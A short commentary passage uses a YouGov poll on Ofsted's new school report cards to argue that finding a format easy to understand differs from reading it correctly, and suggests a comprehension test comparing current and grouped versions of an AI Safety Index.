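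Parents' reactions to Ofsted's report cards are encouraging, although Ofsted commissioned the research. According to Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted relies on parents' views as it 'forces through' inspection changes*, a YouGov poll of 1,090 parents found that seven in ten preferred the new cards and nine in ten thought they were easy to understand. But parents who find a card easy to understand may still misread it. An AI rater could test comprehension cheaply by showing some people the current AI Safety Index and others the grouped version, then asking both groups whether Z.ai is safer than Alibaba Cloud.
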